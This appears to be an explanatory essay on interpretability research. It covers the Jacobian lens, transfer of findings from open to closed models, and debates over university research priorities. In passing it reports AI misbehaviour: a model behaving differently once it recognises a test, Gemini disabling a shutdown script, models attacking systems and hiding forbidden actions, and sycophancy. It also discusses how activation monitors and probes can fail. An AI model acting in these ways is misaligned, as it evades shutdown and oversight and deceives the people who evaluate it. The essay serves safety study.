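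| Reading out tokens at intermediate layers | GPT-2, with the logit lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the Jacobian lens |

The methods in each row transferred, but the companies trained new autoencoders, computed new vectors and traced new circuits for each model. Small models were useful for inventing tools, but the table isn't evidence that a particular circuit from GPT-2 exists in Claude. It also omits ideas that worked in small models but failed when companies tried them, because companies have less reason to publish failures.

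### The Jacobian lens

The last row of the table is the best current example of a method that outsiders can follow from a closed model back to open ones. The logit lens applies the model's last step to earlier layers. It often gives meaningless results in the early layers because it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth. Anthropic's researchers introduced a correction for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

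Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what an activation is likely to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. For layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream h at one position t would change the final-layer vector at that position and each later one, t′. The full set of these sensitivities is a matrix called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand varied prompts:

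J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the matrix that produces the logits, norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

An invented example shows what the correction does. Suppose vectors have two entries, and in the last layer the first entry supports the token "the" and the second supports "bug". In a middle layer the entries have the opposite roles, so an activation of (3, 0) there supports "bug". The logit lens treats the activation as if it came from the last layer and decodes it as "the". The J-lens first applies the averaged Jacobian, which swaps the entries to give (0, 3), and decodes the result as "bug".

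A single prompt mixes what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say with how the model uses it in that particular text. Averaging over many prompts keeps mainly the first. Once the researchers have the matrices, reading an activation takes one extra multiplication. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the matrices for all 126 layers would take up about 68 GB, much less than the model itself.

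When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But the lens showed words the model didn't write, including "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, and others such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or a possible hidden instruction in a search result.

The lens has also been useful in safety tests. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In some evaluations it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before. This is a small-scale version of the experiment needed to address cheema's criticism.

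Interventions provide stronger evidence that the model uses what the lens reads. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few J-lens directions can describe. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the related words from the J-space undid most of the improvement.

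The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a thought available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the same comparison to introduce the work to the public. The usefulness of the lens does not depend on this comparison. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the J-space picks out something significant and helps to make models safer, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results are known. It also reports little change of view on consciousness.

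The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token. The output is also just a list of words, and readers have to decide what they mean together, so it is easy to over-interpret.

### Reproducing the lens on open models

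Anthropic published the paper with invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anyone can explore J-lens output for several open models on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

Anthropic's programme for visiting researchers produced an improved version, the J++ lens, described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. The original gives every position in a text equal weight, although some positions add a lot of noise to the average. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. The result is still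 one matrix per layer. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. They released the code and the fitted lenses, with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

A model of that size fits on one 80 GB GPU, so university researchers can test the method on a recent model, compare that model with random copies, and look for cases in which the method misleads. They cannot check whether the words that Anthropic reports for Claude are correct.

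### Whether the tools work better on large models

Researchers usually worry that a finding from a small model will fail in a large one, but one commenter on an AI safety forum has suggested that it may also be common for methods to work poorly on small models and well on large ones. The commenter's impression is that the Jacobian lens and two other recent tools give much cleaner results on large models such as Claude than on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model or even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If that is right, academics who test a method on a small model may reject one that would have worked on a frontier model.

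Some findings are clearer in larger models. Marks and Tegmark found that a direction for truth worked across topics more clearly in Llama 2 70B than in the 7-billion-parameter version, and Cammarata reported that neurons in larger image models had more specific meanings. A blogger who tried the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 reported a failed replication. The lens reads intermediate conclusions that a model forms but doesn't state, and a very small model may not form any.

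But the remark is an impression, not a measurement. Claude differs from Qwen and Llama in training as well as size, and Anthropic's researchers developed the lens on Claude, where they could adjust it until it worked. They also chose which examples to publish. Other findings suggest that larger models are more complex. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits had more components in larger Pythia models, and Lieberum and colleagues could not fully explain the attention heads they located in Chinchilla. Both patterns could be real, since a large model may represent individual concepts more cleanly while combining more of them to produce an answer.

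Barez and colleagues are less optimistic about larger models. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow and develop kinds of reasoning that nobody can yet trace. They list scalability, generalisability and the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. A fair test of the commenter's impression would apply the same lens, with the same scoring and the same number of adjustments, to models of several sizes from one family. Open-weight models now reach a trillion parameters, so the test does not require a closed model.

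## What universities should work on

University researchers can study open-weight models in detail but closed ones hardly at all, so they have to decide which questions are worth studying in open models. Several prominent researchers gave advice on this in 2025 and 2026. They disagree mainly about whether academics should choose projects for their likely use in AI safety and how long to pursue an idea that has no use yet.

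### Choosing problems for their use in safety

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal during 2025, and in December it called on others, including academics, to do the same. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers start from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that measures progress towards that goal.

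The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They understood little about how the model recognised tests, which the DeepMind team takes as evidence that partial understanding can be enough. But steering can have side effects, which the team says are hard to rule out as the cause of such a change.

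A proxy task can also test how well researchers understand a model. For example, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. The DeepMind team advises trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. Once the prompt stated that shutting down took priority over finishing its maths problems, the model always complied.

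The team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period (its own target is two weeks) if they start in a setting that resembles future AI systems. After that, with at most one extension, they should find a task that confirms what they have learned or drop the project. Toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 small are not suitable settings, because their quirks may not generalise. The team accepts that such models can support great projects, but wants projects that use them to have a more convincing goal and proxy task.

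The team gives this advice partly because its earlier work was disappointing. In 2024 it spent months reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how that error affected their usefulness, and it learned far more from practical tests. Another reason is that recent models show behaviour worth studying directly, such as cheating on tasks and recognising when they are being tested. The team thinks frequent feedback would speed up research even if human-level AI were 20 years away.

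The post also describes a project that does not fit its advice. A team supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two, with no clear goal, studying what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, which suggested a practical test of whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group is more likely to find something interesting because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. By this reasoning, universities should limit curiosity-driven research more than companies do, although universities usually do more of it.

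The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers should commit either to understanding how a model works or to improving a score. The hidden-goal task shows that they can do both at once. But a deadline of a few weeks still encourages researchers to choose questions they can answer quickly.

### The defence of long-term science

In the talk that became *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau replied to the DeepMind team and divided his laboratory's work into three aims. The first, which is closest to the DeepMind programme, is to detect differences between what a model outputs and what it represents internally, including deception. The second is to extend human insight, so that people continue to understand the world as AI becomes more capable. For example, Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Bau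 considers this second aim the most important and thinks the field neglects it.

The third aim is to understand thought. Until recently, human minds were the only clear example of rational thinking. AI provides a second example, which researchers can take apart. Bau compares this to Galileo's use of the telescope in Venice in 1609. The city's senators valued telescopes for spotting distant ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point one at the sky, but when he did, he saw Jupiter's moons, which helped change people's view of Earth's place in the universe.

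A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious and had been working on the structure of the heavens for years. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The two positions now both favour curiosity about an important question, but still differ on whether a practical test has to follow soon.

People forget the failures of curiosity-driven research, so a famous success can't show how often it succeeds. The history of interpretability is more informative. The steering method used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was demonstrated early on in GPT-2 XL, which the DeepMind team would now consider far from the frontier. Sparse autoencoders also began in very small models, and years of work on them have produced mixed results. It would have been hard to predict which idea would prove more useful, which is a reason for universities not to apply one rule to every project.

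### Whether a full explanation is possible

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question the mechanistic programme as a whole. They argue that large neural networks are complex systems, which scientists rarely understand by working up from the smallest parts, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp may have to leave out too much. They prefer a top-down approach that starts with representations spread over many neurons. Their criticism therefore applies more to circuits than to probes and steering vectors, which already work with such representations.

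In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers a similar argument by noting that the complexity of living things does not discourage biologists. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to study because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. This is a good reason to expect progress, but being able to inspect every number does not guarantee a short explanation. Wang and colleagues had full access to GPT-2 small, and their account of how it performs one simple task was still incomplete.

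The DeepMind team partly agrees with the critics. It still regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but says near-complete explanations seem far out of reach. Introducing an interview with Nanda, podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious version of the programme is "probably dead". Cammarata is much more optimistic. If most neurons are already readable, researchers can study a network directly instead of first training a second model to untangle it, and AI agents can run many of the experiments. Researchers would still have to find out how the neurons work together.

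### Potts on usefulness and safety

Some sceptics accept that explanations are possible but doubt that they are needed, because engineers improve AI by trying things and keeping what works. Potts replies that structural engineers also need models of wind, and that theories of cause and effect eventually lead to new techniques. In one of his examples from AI, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising an image model's internals in 2013 to design a better model. In another, the discovery of induction heads led to improved state-space models, a family of alternatives to transformers that includes Mamba. These improvements might have come anyway, but they show how a finding from a small model can matter without explaining any particular frontier model.

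Potts finds the objection about safety the hardest to answer. In 2025 GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. As far as the public knows, OpenAI discovered this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt, without analysing circuits or activations. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to offer. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely first on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to fail eventually.

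The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published after Potts's essay, comes closer to a success story because steering revealed behaviour that the usual tests had missed. But company researchers did this work on a closed model.

Potts advises the field to strengthen its theory, analyse things that people care about, improve more models and diversify away from safety. The last recommendation conflicts most with the DeepMind team's advice. Whether to follow it depends partly on a researcher's goals, since someone mainly concerned about the danger from advanced AI has little reason to move to linguistics. Diversifying would benefit universities as a whole, because the research would keep some of its value even if its safety applications failed.

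### Actionable interpretability

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that covers both safety and other uses. Under this standard, a study is actionable if its insights guide decisions towards goals outside interpretability. These must be decisions that someone would not otherwise have made, such as removing harmful training examples or overriding a medical prediction.

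Orgad and colleagues rate studies on concreteness, which is how precisely a study describes the action, and validation, which is how well the researchers have shown that it works. A paper that says only that its results "could inform safety research" scores low on both. The indirect object circuit also scores low on both, although they consider such groundwork essential. Methods for editing facts score high on both, because researchers have specified them exactly and measured their effects.

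Under the standard, researchers should name a problem and an audience, propose an action and, where possible, test it on large models with realistic data. They should compare the action with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, and check that it does not damage the model's other abilities. Results should also hold across random seeds, architectures and model sizes. One suggested test is whether a circuit or feature found in a toy setting transfers to a frontier model without researchers having to find it again.

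Universities can meet most of this standard with open models, but they need a company's help for the last test. Orgad and colleagues recognise this difficulty and also blame incentives, because a paper can be accepted for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

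In answer to Bau, Orgad and colleagues agree that not every study needs an immediate use. They also argue that practical success is evidence that a finding reflects the model and not just the method of analysis. But an action based on a finding can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact in a model worked well whether or not tracing had located that fact in the edited layer. Researchers should therefore test separately whether an action works and whether the explanation for it is correct.

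### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining neural networks by dividing them into understandable parts. Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying how models think and generalise, at different levels of detail.

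Developers may no longer be able to monitor models by reading what the models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants better monitors that read activations. It also needs to find out why its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and what the models represented internally at the time.

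Two leading company teams no longer have complete explanation as their main goal, which leaves more of that work to universities. Neglect alone is not a good reason to take up a topic. Companies may have dropped it because they need quick results, or because the people who knew it best stopped expecting it to succeed, and the DeepMind team gives both kinds of reason. Universities have the strongest case for working on questions that companies dropped because the answers would take too long, such as what makes an explanation unique or how mechanisms form during training.

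Anthropic does some basic science itself, and it has better access to its own models than any university. Academics who choose the same short-term safety problems will often compete with people who have newer models, more computing power and private data. They can still contribute where the problem also occurs in open models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used open-weight models for *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, although they did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous information appeared to hide it rather than remove it. A university group could repeat this work with the same public models.

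### Checking the companies' tools

Universities can also test methods that companies release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

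The training does not directly reward true descriptions. A description could contain an invented detail and still help rebuild the activation, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a tool of this kind can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Anthropic's researchers checked their case studies with other methods and released the code and trained versions for popular open models. Academics can therefore look for false descriptions, compare the tool with simpler ones, and test it on models whose hidden goals they already know.

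Checks like these can expose problems before anyone relies on a monitor. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, examines whether activations can warn of a harmful act before a model commits it. The paper tests three methods on open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and reports three negative results. The probes detected the situation the model was in rather than the action it would take. A monitor with this fault could raise the same alarm whether the model was about to do harm or refuse.

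A negative result in an open model shows that a method is not reliable in general, though the method may still work in some frontier models. A company that wants to depend on it should therefore provide evidence from its own model.

### What six kinds of research need

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six research orientations, which differ in how much they require of a university. The access and computing needs in the table are estimates based on the methods and models described earlier.

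| Orientation | Aim | Access needed | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety interventions, tested on proxy tasks | Open weights, or a recent closed model if only it shows the behaviour | Often low, since probes and steering are cheap |
| Ambitious | Complete mechanistic understanding | All parameters and activations | Low for tiny networks, very high for large ones |
| Developmental | How models learn | Training checkpoints, ideally from several seeds | Low for small existing models, high for training new ones |
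| Across time | The causes of a model's behaviour | Weights, and often checkpoints and training data | Moderate to high |
| Introspective | Models that interpret themselves | Weights, to compare a model's account with its activations | Low for asking questions, high for training a model to answer them |
| Automated | Discovery on a larger scale | Weights of the model under study, and a capable model to run experiments | High, because of the number of experiments |

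Developmental research, which studies how models change during training, suits universities especially well. Pythia and OLMo provide the checkpoints it needs, and Trott's study ran on a laptop. Its weakness is that nobody outside the frontier companies can observe their models during training.

Introspective research can require a lot of memory even with a small model. Both parts of Anthropic's translation tool begin as copies of the model under study. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the original and two copies need 48 GB at two bytes per parameter, and training the copies takes considerably more memory.

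Universities can use closed frontier models to automate research on open models, even though outsiders cannot inspect the closed models' internals. Shone and Dunlap, for example, used a Claude agent to choose neurons in open models. A university that can pay for the queries can do the same, so better closed models may speed up the study of open ones. The agent's conclusions need the same tests as a person's.

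### Which research depends on transfer

If safety research on open models is meant to make closed frontier models safer, its value depends heavily on whether the results transfer. The DeepMind team expects methods to transfer more often than specific findings. It argues that most insights about a model very different from future systems are not directly useful, but can show which methods are worth trying on those systems. This fits the record of steering and autoencoders described earlier. A detailed circuit for deception in an 8-billion-parameter model would be much harder to use on a frontier model.

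The same is true of recent claims about readable neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to private architectures, but expects some of the work to carry over. Orgad and colleagues' test of transfer from toy settings matters most for research of this kind.

Some theory doesn't depend on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. Sutter and colleagues proved that a test of causal abstraction is meaningless if it allows unlimited maps. Their proof applies to any frontier model that meets its assumptions, and nobody needs to inspect the model to know this. Theories that predict what networks will learn still need to be checked in large models.

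In linguistics, one model can settle some questions. If a theory says that no system could learn a certain grammatical rule from text alone, a small open model that has done so refutes the theory, whether or not the finding holds in Claude or GPT. Interpretability can help show that the model uses the rule and not a shortcut that gives the same answers on the test sentences.

For cognitive science, findings from models need to hold in people. The lookback mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found provides a precise hypothesis about how a mind could keep track of someone else's beliefs. Only experiments on people can show whether human minds do anything similar, so studying a larger language model would not help much. Bau's second aim also needs evidence from people, since a chess concept extends human insight only if players can learn it.

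Open-weight models also matter in their own right, because companies and individuals use them. If a hospital runs a model that gives biased medical advice, an explanation of the bias is useful to the hospital even if it applies to no other model.

For projects that do depend on transfer, the choice of model can make a large difference with little extra work. Researchers could finish a project by repeating their main experiments on the largest or most recent open model they can access, as Prakash and colleagues did. They would need to state in advance what result would count against transfer, because a search for the same circuit can easily find something that only resembles it.
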